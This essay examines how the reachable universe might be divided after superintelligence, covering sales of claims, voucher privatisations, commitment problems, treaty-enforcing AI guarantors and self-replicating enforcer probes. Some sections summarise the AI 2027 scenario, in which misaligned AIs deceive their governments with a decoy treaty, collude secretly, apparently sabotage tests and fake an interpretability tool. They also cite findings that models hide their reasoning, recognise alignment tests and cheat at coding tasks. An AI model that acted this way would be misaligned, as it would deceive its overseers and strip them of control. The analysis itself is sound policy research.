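Many claimants may have wants that no number of galaxies would satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a mind with many limited wants can't be satisfied if it also has a single unlimited one. It applies this to people as well as AIs: you can have enough oxygen, but you might keep improving the world for as long as you saw easy ways to do it. A contributor to the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects to run out of selfish desires almost immediately, and would leave the rest of the universe for the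 welfare of other minds. That plan is generous, but it would still use every remaining galaxy, and someone with a different idea of welfare would want the same ones.

Some wants depend on what other people have. A ruler who wants more galaxies than any rival gains nothing from a larger universe, and no division can satisfy two such rulers.

There are so many reachable stars that a claimant who wants as much as possible would lose less than a thousandth of one per cent by letting each living person have a million. Even a very strong party might accept that in return for the others' consent, so a minimum for every person should be one of the easiest terms to negotiate, while the shares of the parties who want everything would be the hardest.

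## Whether claims may be bought and sold

A minimum share for every person may not last if people can sell it. Claimants who want as much as possible could buy out those who want only a few stars, and an equal division could end with a few people owning most of the galaxies. The most detailed plan for space so far, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would allow such sales.

### The plan for space in AI 2040

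Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published the scenario in July 2026 to recommend how governments should handle superintelligence. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, so people in government may read this one too. Astral Codex Ten explains that the team put the space material in an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

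Commentators on the epilogue and supplement report these terms:

- Everyone receives a claim. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* puts its expected size at a ten-billionth of the total, or about two galaxies.
- Holders can exchange their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement floats a waiting period before people may sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic.
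- A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically.
- Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, limit what owners may do.

These terms are only a sketch. One of the scenario's authors writes in the same discussion that by 2040 people should mostly be handing such problems to AIs, and that the epilogue illustrates what the solutions might look like.

The universal rights would bind buyers as well as the original holders, so nobody could buy a galaxy to torture people there. But the supplement concedes that a superintelligence might have to think hard about how to define torture and slavery, partly because it is unclear what counts as a bad experience. One commenter thinks bans on torture and slavery are far from enough. Another suggests that the rules might include a right to leave, and thinks a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define. A right to leave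 would be of little use to someone millions of light-years from the next galaxy, unless owners had to set aside space for dissenters within their own. Forethought notes that the supplement suggests putting an AI on every probe to protect property rights, and that AI could also enforce the universal rights.

### What buyers and sellers gain

Many people don't care what happens a billion light-years away. Suppose Ana, who cares mostly about nearby stars, would give up her remote galaxies for a house by the sea, and Ben would give up such a house for more galaxies. If they trade, both are better off. An official trying to match galaxies to people would have to ask everyone what they wanted and hope for honest answers. In a market, people only have to accept or refuse offers.

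Remote galaxies would earn Ben no income, so he would be paying for the power to decide what the first settlers do there. The most eager buyers would therefore probably be people with strong views about what should happen there, such as utilitarians who want to create as much happiness as possible, religious groups, and people who would like whole civilisations to worship them.

Allowing sales could also make an equal division easier to negotiate. Rich people who would otherwise block it might agree if they expected to buy more galaxies later. But anyone who objects to the rich owning most of the universe will see that prospect as a reason to forbid sales.

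The usual argument for markets is that resources go to whoever values them most, but this is reliable only when buyers are about equally rich. A billionaire who is mildly curious about galaxies might spend $1 million, a thousandth of their fortune, on a claim. They would outbid someone who wanted to build a good society there and was willing to spend all of their $50,000 on the claim.

A high bid does not show that the buyer has good plans. The commenter who estimated the size of each claim objects to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that agreeing to tolerate each other's religions has worked better than most other deals people have tried. Allowing sales would not settle their disagreement, because fanatics could buy claims eagerly or refuse to sell their own at any price.

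### Whether anyone could afford them

The same commenter doubts that many people would sell their claims, or even could. Giving everyone a claim would flood the market, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them, even from owners who care only a little about their galaxies.

Whether this is right depends on how unequal people are. Suppose each person has one claim, and buyers spend a fraction *b* of the world's wealth on a fraction *f* of all the claims. The average price is then

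(*b* / *f*) × average wealth per person.

Average wealth today is about $62,500 per person. The richest 1% own very roughly 40% of the total, while the poorest half own an average of $2,500 each. If the richest 1% spent a twentieth of their wealth on the claims of the poorest half, then *b* would be 0.02 and *f* would be 0.5, so they could pay $2,500 per claim. That would double the average seller's wealth, and many people who need medicine or a better home would probably accept. If they all did, the richest 1% would own 51% of the galaxies.

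In the scenario, however, ordinary people are no longer poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, a "citizen's dividend" reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post. If the buyers' wealth grew by the same factor, the $2,500 offer would become $500,000, less than four months' dividend. To offer three years' dividend, the richest 1% would have to spend about half their wealth.

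The commenter's doubt is therefore much more plausible in the scenario than today. A large, secure income may protect people from bad sales better than any rule about selling, though it would not help people in countries that paid no dividend.

Even a few sales could create very large holdings. If the richest 1% bought a tenth of everyone else's claims, they would have about 11% of the galaxies, eleven times an equal share. In exchange, they could offer things that economic growth cannot make more plentiful, such as land on a popular coast, or they could buy slowly over several centuries.

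### The objection from permanent inequality

The critic who proposed allocating space in shells of 1,000 light-years also made the main case against sales. The critic ranks the scenario among the best 5% of futures one could expect, but objects to treating the epilogue's inequality as acceptable. In the epilogue, the wealthy end up in control, and the critic points out that this happens only because people may exchange claims for assets on Earth. Whoever happened to be rich in the decade when AI overtook humans could then stay ahead forever.

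The critic thinks extra years of life might continue to matter, unlike extra rooms in a mansion, which soon don't. If how long people live depends on the resources they own, someone with one galaxy would live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

If trading left one person with a single galaxy and another with a thousand, the inequality would be less alarming than it sounds. Over its lifetime, a star like the Sun gives off enough energy to power a human body for about 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> years. If people could store that energy and nothing else killed them, a galaxy of 100 billion such stars would last one person about 4 × 10<sup>45</sup> years, and a thousand galaxies would last 4 × 10<sup>48</sup> years. Someone who valued every extra year equally would consider the longer life a thousand times better. But if they valued each tenfold increase in lifespan equally, they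 would consider the gain over a normal 100-year life only about 7% larger with a thousand galaxies than with one.

The inequality matters more if owners use their galaxies to create other people, who would have had no part in the sale. The owner of a thousand galaxies could then decide how a thousand times as many people begin their lives, within whatever limits the universal rights set.

The critic adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty, for example because they are homeless or can't get medicine, although even the poor there are much better off than their ancestors. New kinds of scarcity might likewise appear among people who are rich by today's standards. This seems a better argument for guaranteeing everyone a minimum than for banning the sale of anything above it.

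Allowing sales would also restore the incentive to compete for wealth before the signing, even if everyone were due to receive the same claim, because people could later use that wealth to buy galaxies. Large owners could then use their wealth to change the rules in their favour, so inequality might keep growing.

All this assumes that property rights last. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects that assumption, but a reply in its discussion defends it as one possibility worth planning for, since companies may build AIs that follow their specifications faithfully and have no wish to redistribute wealth. *Dos Capital* points out that predictions of unlimited inequality also assume people will keep investing sensibly in a world of minds far better than their own. Someone deciding whether to sell a galaxy would have the same difficulty choosing sensibly, especially if only the buyer had a superintelligent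 negotiator.

### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The critic cites post-Soviet Russia as a warning. Ordinary people there received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had taken control. The critic is largely right about the outcome, but the cheap sales were only part of the cause.

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash straight away. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, so many families badly needed money, and few could judge what a factory was worth. The prices paid at voucher auctions implied that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as the American cereal maker Kellogg.

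Ordinary citizens also competed with insiders. Workers and managers could buy shares in their own companies on special terms, and by 1994 they held about two-thirds of the shares in the typical privatised firm. Managers then often bought their workers' shares.

Some of the largest fortunes had little to do with vouchers. In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from banks and pledged its stakes in about a dozen big companies, including the oil company Yukos and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel. When it didn't repay the loans, buyers connected to the banks got the stakes cheaply in auctions the banks had organised. By 2003, some 22 business groups controlled about 40% of Russian industry.

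A ban on selling vouchers would have prevented some of this, but not the government's sale of its own stakes to well-connected bankers. A plan that keeps most galaxies in reserve for later release would have to guard against the same kind of deal.

Russia also shows why the timing of sales matters. In the AI 2040 scenario, the yearly dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Someone who sold a claim in 2033 for a year's dividend would have received less than six days' worth of the 2035 dividend. A waiting period could prevent such mistakes if it also voided promises to sell later. Otherwise, buyers could pay poor people now and collect their claims on the first day that sales are legal.

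### Claims that nobody may sell

The critic would go further and make claims inalienable, so that a holder could never sell or otherwise transfer them, use them as security for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats Social Security benefits and most pension rights similarly, and people can't sell themselves into slavery.

Alaska is a closer precedent. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 80,000 of them shares in new corporations, which received 44 million acres. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As the ban's expiry approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and take control of the land. In 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. They have generally kept it. But these shareholders can receive dividends without selling,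 whereas the owner of a remote galaxy would receive nothing from it unless they sold their claim.

The critic expects that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output back to Earth. Sending material back might work for nearby stars, but not for most galaxies. An owner with no plans for a remote galaxy could leave it empty or let someone else manage it.

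A few managers can gain control of many people's claims even when nobody sells. Czechoslovakia privatised companies through vouchers in the early 1990s and did not let citizens sell their vouchers to each other. Citizens could still entrust them to investment funds, some of which promised to pay back ten times what a voucher book had cost. In the first round, funds received more than 70% of the vouchers' investment points. Some fund managers later stripped the companies of their assets.

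A ban would be even easier to evade with galaxies. A rich person could pay an owner to load a probe with instructions to, for example, build a society devoted to the rich person's religion. The owner would still hold the claim, but once the probe could no longer be recalled, the rich person would have what a buyer would want. To stop this, officials would have to investigate why owners had chosen their instructions, and they could easily mistake a sincere conversion for the result of a bribe.

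The ban would also prevent many harmless exchanges. Ana could not swap her remote galaxies for Ben's nearby stars, although neither would be using money to build up a larger share. The ban would also make it much harder for people with different moral outlooks to make the trades that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. An agreement could allow people to exchange space only for other space, but they could evade this rule with secret payments. If Ana gave Ben a thousand galaxies for one ordinary star, officials would have reason to suspect that he had also paid her with something on Earth.

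Another compromise is to let people sell all but a fixed minimum of their claim. If each person received an equal share and had to keep a billion stars, they could still trade more than 99% of their claim, and even a bad bargain would leave them enough energy for an extremely long life. This would address the fear of poverty, but it would not stop one person from buying most of the remaining stars.

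A cap on holdings would limit how concentrated ownership could become. If nobody could own more than ten times an equal share, owning everything would always take at least a tenth of the original number of holders. With a cap of a thousand times, 8 million people could own everything. Buyers could try to get round either limit by using relatives, companies or digital copies of themselves as nominal owners, so the cap, like the original division, would have to count a person and all their copies as one holder.

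## Why parties would keep the agreement before launch

Rules on minimum shares and sales matter only if the parties keep the agreement until the first probes leave, which could be decades after they sign it. Nobody receives a galaxy in the meantime, but the parties' relative strength may change a great deal. A government that accepted half of the galaxies when it signed may later be able to take four-fifths, and its rival may foresee this.

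This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit everyone fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used the idea to help explain why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

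### Why the weaker side might launch first

Suppose A and B have agreed to take 50 galaxies each out of 100, and whoever breaks the agreement loses the equivalent of 10. At first they are equally strong. Either could take 50 by launching, but would have only 40 left after the loss, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

B then learns that A will soon be strong enough to take 80. Launching then would leave A with 70 after losses, 20 more than its agreed share. A might not need to launch, because it could threaten to break the agreement unless B accepted new shares. A would accept no less than 70, so B could get at most 30. B can get 40 by launching now, so it does, although both sides would have preferred 50 each.

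An extra penalty that A would suffer for breaking the agreement would help. Promising B more would not solve the problem, because even if A promised B 60, B would expect A to take that back too once it could.

| Extra penalty on A | What A gets by breaking the agreement later | The most B can hope for by waiting | What B gets by launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
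| 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

A penalty of at least 20 restores the deal, because A then gains nothing by breaking it. With a penalty between 10 and 20, A would still demand more than half, and B would wait only if it expected to bargain well. If A sees only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to be at least 40.

Limiting the shift in power would also work. Without any extra penalty, A would keep to the split of 50 each if it could take no more than 60. If it could take between 60 and 70, A would demand a larger share, but B might still do better by waiting than by launching. If A could take more than 70, B would launch.

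*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that several kinds of war share one mechanism, a large, rapid shift in power. A state may attack before its rival grows stronger, or because striking first gives an advantage. Two states may also fight over something that would make its owner stronger, as in Powell's example of the Golan Heights in 1967. All of this could apply before a launch to the stars, since AI might make one side much stronger within a few years, launching first might give an advantage, and the Sun's energy would strengthen whoever controlled it.

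Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. If A and B both want the whole of Andromeda, they can toss a coin for it instead of fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result while it can still send a probe.

Countries do not always attack a rival they expect to grow stronger. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew its monopoly would end, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. A war would have been enormously destructive. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but that took only a single air raid. Launching a probe early might be more like the raid than a war, because it could be quick and need not kill anyone.

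### What could make the stronger side pay

Party B could not impose the penalty itself, because the risk of party A breaking the agreement arises only once A is much stronger. The Treaty of Zaragoza included a fine, but no court could collect it from a king. A treaty on galaxies would need a penalty that could be enforced.

A could deposit assets with other countries, which would keep them if A broke the agreement. But for the penalty to be 20, A would have to value the deposit as much as a fifth of the reachable universe. A government that cares little about distant galaxies might value its deposit that highly. A party that wants as many galaxies as possible would not, and that party is the most likely to break the agreement.

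The AI Futures Project's Plan A recommends "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. Losing that hardware would be a more serious penalty, because A needs it to stay ahead. The threat would stop working if A learned to hide or defend its computers. Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which would make a large shift in power less likely.

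Openness could also make a division more stable, so inspectors at launch sites and AI laboratories could help even if they had no power to punish anyone. In a paper discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If B can see A starting to build a decisive weapon, B can threaten to act before A finishes, which may deter A from starting. If B cannot see what A is building, A may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and B may attack on suspicion alone.

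A and B could also launch together before A pulled ahead. Each would then get its 50, but they would lose the time for reflection that the agreement was meant to give them.

### Forced renegotiation and justified revision

In the example, A demands a larger share because it has become stronger, not because anything about the galaxies has changed. But sometimes the parties will learn something that they would have wanted to take into account when they signed. Astronomers might discover that B's galaxies contain half as much matter as expected, or that aliens have already settled a third of A's. People might also come to recognise a kind of mind as conscious after signing a treaty that gave it nothing.

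One test of whether a revision is justified or forced is whether the party proposing it would accept the same rule if it benefited the other side. This test is hard to enforce because a strong party can claim that new information requires the change it wants. New information and bargaining power can also both contribute to a revision. When governments revised the seabed rules in 1994, metal prices had fallen short of early hopes, but the countries with mining technology were also able to wait for better terms.

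A badly written revision clause could bring back the commitment problem. Suppose the treaty lets A claim up to 10 more points if new evidence justifies it, and B expects A to control the evidence. B should then expect to get 40 points instead of 50, which is no more than it would get by launching now. The parties could reduce this danger by listing the discoveries that would count, choosing in advance who will make the measurements, and compensating losers from a reserve instead of from the other side's share.

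*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan lets the parties' strength decide too much. Under the plan, countries would prohibit a way of training AI if a majority considered it unsafe, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout". The critique calls this a channel for the well-informed use of force, and argues that real agreements are meant to limit what the parties can bargain over later. If clout also decided who got which galaxies, A's share would grow with its strength, and B would again have a reason to launch early.

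### The bargain in AI 2027

An enforcer stronger than both parties, and controlled by neither, could make them keep the agreement. No such enforcer exists between great powers, but some writers think the parties could build one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, two superintelligences design a third to enforce their treaty.

In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China are both building robot armies in July 2028. The American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to a committee of executives and officials. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. It does not care about China and wants to accumulate computing power and do research forever.

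In AI 2027, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers the American AI, Safer-4, a deal. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The AIs choose the percentages by something close to a game-theoretic calculation, though the scenario doesn't give the figures. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. AI 2027's own summary describes the Chinese AI's reward as "some resources in the depth of space".

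The two AIs do not trust each other at all. They jointly design Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining, and computer chips that can run nothing else. While inspectors watch, both countries then replace their old chips in stages over several months. They start with the most important chips, so that either country would soon lose a lot by backing out.

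In the scenario, neither side would back out halfway, because it would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that Consensus-1 already ran as well as everything the other side had. Suppose that strength simply adds up and that Consensus-1 runs 30% of A's infrastructure when A breaks the treaty. If A and B each started with 100, A would have 70 against 130. But if A started with 80 and B with 20, A would have 56 against 44 and might still win. A would become the weaker side only once Consensus-1 ran more than 37.5% of its infrastructure. The replacement therefore has to begin while the parties are fairly equal, or A has to convert more of its chips before B converts any.

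The Chinese government never learns about the real bargain. DeepCent-2 shows it a decoy treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. In 2030, the AIs help to bring down the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup. So two AIs may agree on a division of space that satisfies them both but betrays the people one of them was supposed to represent.

In the other ending, both AIs are misaligned. They propose a successor that will supposedly want both America and China to flourish, and the two countries install it under international monitoring. It actually serves a compromise between the AIs' own goals, and it kills almost everyone in 2030. In both endings the public sees a peace treaty, a jointly designed AI and inspectors checking that the old chips are gone, so no one could tell which ending they were in by watching the installation.

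Neither ending is a recommendation, and a story cannot show that such a guarantor would work, but the story does describe how one might arise without either side having to trust the other. A reader commenting on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a variant in which Consensus-1 would limit one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leave the rest for people to distribute, for example by selling companies the right to mine asteroids.

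### How long a guarantor could last

Even a guarantor that worked well at first might change over time. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget what the founders meant or come to want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AI could avoid this and pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

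Computers can store information in many copies and correct errors by comparing them, so the text of a treaty and the AI that interprets it could survive almost unchanged. If a new case came up after a million years, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it what the treaty required. If a working copy began to behave differently from the original, the others could replace it, so rebels would need to overcome all the copies at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could also withstand attack if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

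In a division of galaxies, A's growth would then no longer matter, provided the guarantor grew stronger too. But the argument assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. A stable guarantor with the wrong goals would be as hard to remove as one with the right goals. B also has to be confident about the guarantor's goals before it is installed, because neither side could do much about them afterward.

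### Checking what the guarantor will do

The governments in *AI 2027* already have trouble checking an ordinary AI. American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer tests. The Chinese have older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since by then it more or less runs security at China's datacentres. In the other ending, an American AI builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, but wrongly reports that the AI's own thoughts are harmless.

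Real developers are also far from being able to verify a treaty AI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before release. They call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

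UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In 96% of cases, one model considered that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The report also says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and an incident during the institute's own testing showed that they sometimes do not. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

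Verifying a treaty AI would be much harder than monitoring today's agents. Developers have full access to their own models and mostly need to catch mistakes in tasks that last hours or days. B would have to predict how a system far cleverer than its inspectors will behave for millions of years, partly from evidence that A helped produce.

*AI 2027* suggests that if engineers learn to align a superintelligence with a company's instructions, they can also align one with a treaty. This seems true of A's engineers, but B also needs to know that they used the agreed text and did not make the guarantor secretly loyal to A. *AI 2027* discusses the danger of secret loyalty at length in the case of company executives. Designing the system together would help only if B's engineers understood every part of it.

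The parties could check simpler promises sooner. Inspectors can confirm that a datacentre is switched off, although each side would assume that the other had hidden a few. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research about 5% as fast. The parties might tolerate that for a few years, but eventually the side that had hidden more computing power would gain an advantage. A freeze on launches and AI research could therefore give the parties time to work on verification, but that time would probably be limited.

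### Keeping both sides from changing it

*AI 2027* suggests sealing each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that checks what the chip is running. Each side would help design the boxes and supervise their installation in the other's datacentres, and inspectors would return regularly. This would protect the existing chips, but A could still build a secret factory for ordinary ones, so the guarantor would also have to watch the supply of chipmaking equipment and electricity.

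If nobody can change the guarantor, its mistakes can't be corrected. Its designers might have written a bad definition of a galaxy, or made an error that appears only when two probes arrive at once. The treaty could allow changes that both sides approve, but then A could use its wealth or its armies to pressure B into approving larger shares for A. The guarantor could ignore consent it considered forced, but it would then be deciding which government decisions count, and many governments might refuse to give an AI that power.

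The parties might more easily accept a narrower guarantor, whose only power was to stop launches that lacked both sides' approval. Neither side could then seize the other's galaxies with new probes, and a mistake would usually cause delay instead of an irreversible loss. However, either side could block all launches forever, so B could demand a larger share in exchange for its approval. The parties might also want the guarantor to follow the probes because, as Forethought points out, nobody could punish violations in distant galaxies after they happened.

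### People outside the agreement

A guarantor that runs only on American and Chinese chips would not stop a company in a third country from launching. In *AI 2027*, Russia hints at countermeasures and some European leaders call for an AI of their own, but they are too far behind to matter. Other countries eventually join a world government that is called the UN but is obviously under American control. Outsiders are not a problem in this scenario because the signatories are overwhelmingly strong.

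If outsiders could catch up, even a small risk from each would add up to a large one. Suppose 20 outside countries and companies each had a 1% chance per year of building a launcher that the guarantor could not reach. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed within ten years would be about 87%. A and B might therefore each want to launch before an outsider did. Offering outsiders shares would give them less reason to launch, and inspecting them would make it harder for them to build a launcher, but inspections would require their consent or force.

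Governments might hand out claims to galaxies freely because they seem worthless, and then find that the holders use them to justify demands on Earth. In a satirical story by Vladlen Bakhnov, which a commenter posted in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, six great powers divide six planets that they won't be able to reach for two centuries. A weak country insists on getting something too and asks for the Sun. Its president later bills a neighbour for a year's sunlight and threatens it with nuclear bombs if it does not pay.

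### Whether any claim would survive superintelligence

*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that any claims to galaxies would be left to enforce once a superintelligence exists. It criticizes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies, but most of its argument also applies to treaties. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while someone powerful upholds them. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had the power to. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any state, so it could ignore human claims or persuade people to sign them away.

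According to the essay, several AIs might respect each other's property to avoid fighting. But people would not be parties to that arrangement, just as dogs that mark trees are not parties to human contracts. Even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. In terms of the earlier example, the AI is a third party whose strength grows from almost nothing to more than everyone else's combined.

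This is a strong objection to any division that relies on promises between governments. A treaty AI is meant to answer it by having the most powerful system uphold the claims. Whether that works depends on whether the AI is aligned, and the essay predicts that an unaligned superintelligence would keep the universe for itself.

Several replies in the discussion accept much of this but think the essay goes too far. One commenter puts more than 90% probability on outcomes in which a superintelligence ignores property rights. In some of the remaining outcomes, a small group controls an obedient AI and has to divide up the use of its capabilities. The group might give each person a region of space to use freely, with a few common rules, such as a ban on torture. The essay's author replies that the group would have to be very small, or one member would quickly use the AI to get rid of the others.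 The group's members would face the same commitment problem, and it would be most severe if one of them had better access to the AI.

One commenter thinks property rights could last because AIs may follow their companies' specifications, and doubts that one person could secretly change those specifications. The commenter argues that anyone seeking personal control would have to involve the alignment team and hide the change from shareholders and the government, and compares this to a hospital chief executive trying to have patients they dislike poisoned. Others reply that a plotter could divide the work into steps that each look harmless, and that a whole company might betray everyone else. Current AIs also cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they do not follow their specifications reliably.

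A more theoretical reply uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on why animals respect territory. Suppose an attacker has a chance *w* of winning something worth *V*, and suffers an injury worth *C* if it loses. On average it gains

*wV* − (1 − *w*)*C*.

If *C* is three times *V*, attacking is worthwhile only when the attacker's chance of winning is above 75%. Evenly matched animals therefore do better if they leave a territory to whoever got there first. Tracking collars show that neighbouring wolf packs largely stay out of each other's areas. The commenter suggests that AIs might similarly respect human property because violating it could weaken the convention that protects their own.

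The formula also shows the weakness of that reply. A superintelligence taking a galaxy from a human would be almost certain to win, so how much it would lose in a defeat would hardly matter to it. It would hold back only if other AIs treated an attack on a human claim as a threat to themselves, but the AIs could easily agree on a convention that excluded humans. Humans would be more likely to be included if they made their claims part of the rules between AIs while they could still decide which AIs to build.

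## Rules carried by the probes themselves

An AI that governments installed on Earth to guarantee their agreement could block an unauthorised launch, but it could do very little about probes that had already left, or about settlers in one galaxy who decided to take another. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry its own means of enforcing the agreement.

### Punishment that arrives too late

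If settlers 10 million light-years away seized a neighbouring galaxy that belonged to somebody else, Earth would learn of it 10 million years later. A fleet that left at once and flew at 80% of light speed would need another 12.5 million years to get there. The settlers could cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in about 200,000 years at half light speed, so they would have had ample time to settle and fortify it. If holding a galaxy is much easier than conquering it, the fleet would probably lose.

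The threat of such a fleet would not deter many people either. A loss 22.5 million years away counts for practically nothing to someone who discounts the future by only 0.001 per cent a year. Settlers who cared equally about all times might take the threat more seriously, but only if they believed that somebody on Earth would still want to pay for the expedition instead of leaving the job to another galaxy.

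Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship between England and Australia in the 19th century. A message to Andromeda takes ten million times as long. Even within the Milky Way, news can take up to 100,000 years. The proposal therefore puts an enforcer in every inhabited star system to prevent violations instead of punishing them.

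### What the nightwatchman would do

The name comes from the "nightwatchman state", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that only enforces contracts and protects people and property. Forethought's version would protect property in space, as AI 2040's supplement suggested, and would also enforce bans on destroying the universe and on creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

Destroying the universe may be physically possible. On some theories, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough event could start vacuum decay, in which a bubble of different physics expands at light speed and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that a civilisation with mature technology could trigger it on purpose.

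Under the plan, people agree on the code and the design before launch. Forethought suggests waiting until technology has nearly matured, because people will then know better which dangers the code has to cover. Very slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could launch without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes to exempt.

After landing, the nightwatchman must stay stronger than everyone else in the colony combined. It watches the growth of industry and the creation of any new superintelligence. Any new superintelligence must either share its aims or lack the means to interfere. Staying stronger is easiest at first, when the colony consists only of what the probe has built. If the nightwatchman started with a hundred times the settlers' strength and then stopped growing, settlers who doubled their industry every ten years would overtake it in less than 70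 years. It must therefore either grow with the colony or limit the colony's growth.

The nightwatchman also controls every later launch. A probe may leave only if it carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys any limits on how much energy settlers may use for speed. The rules therefore spread with the settlement, and no central government has to send inspectors. To protect an advance division, the nightwatchman would also need a map of the claims so that it could refuse a launch towards somebody else's galaxy.

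People could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce private contracts. In the earlier bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, Andy's local nightwatchman could inspect his computers and make him comply, so Earl would not have to trust Andy or wait millions of years for news. Forethought is less sure about having nightwatchmen collect taxes for scientific research or defence against aliens.

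### How rarely it may fail

The essay asks for "100% reliability", but a footnote relaxes this: the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If each of *N* galaxies has an independent chance *p* of ever failing, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*Np*</sup>.

With 20 billion galaxies, keeping this below 1% requires *p* to be no more than about 5 in 10 trillion.

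| Chance that a given galaxy ever fails | Expected failures among 20 billion galaxies | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 20 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 in 10 trillion | 0.01 | 1% |

Each star system would have to be much more reliable than this, because a failure in one system is enough to make its galaxy fail. If settlers occupied all of the 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> stars in Ord's estimate, the chance of failure per star would have to be between 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> and 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. These figures cover the whole period of enforcement, so a nightwatchman that operated for billions of years would need an even smaller chance of failing in any one year.

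Whether such reliability is necessary depends on whether a failure would spread. A single failure that caused vacuum decay could destroy every galaxy that light from it can still reach. If rebels instead took over their own galaxy and attacked the neighbours, the neighbours' defences would probably contain them. At a failure rate of one in a million, rebels would then take over 20,000 galaxies, and the other 99.9999% would be safe.

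Empty galaxies have no defences, so rebels could do much more damage before settlement was complete. Defences also don't protect people whom rebels torture inside their own territory. That harm grows with the number of failures, and 20,000 galaxies of suffering would be appalling even if they were a tiny fraction of the total.

### Mistakes in copying

A nightwatchman probe that copies itself to every star might change by accident. Biologists studied a similar problem in cells, whose protein-making machinery helps build its own replacements. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) applies their findings to self-replicating probes.

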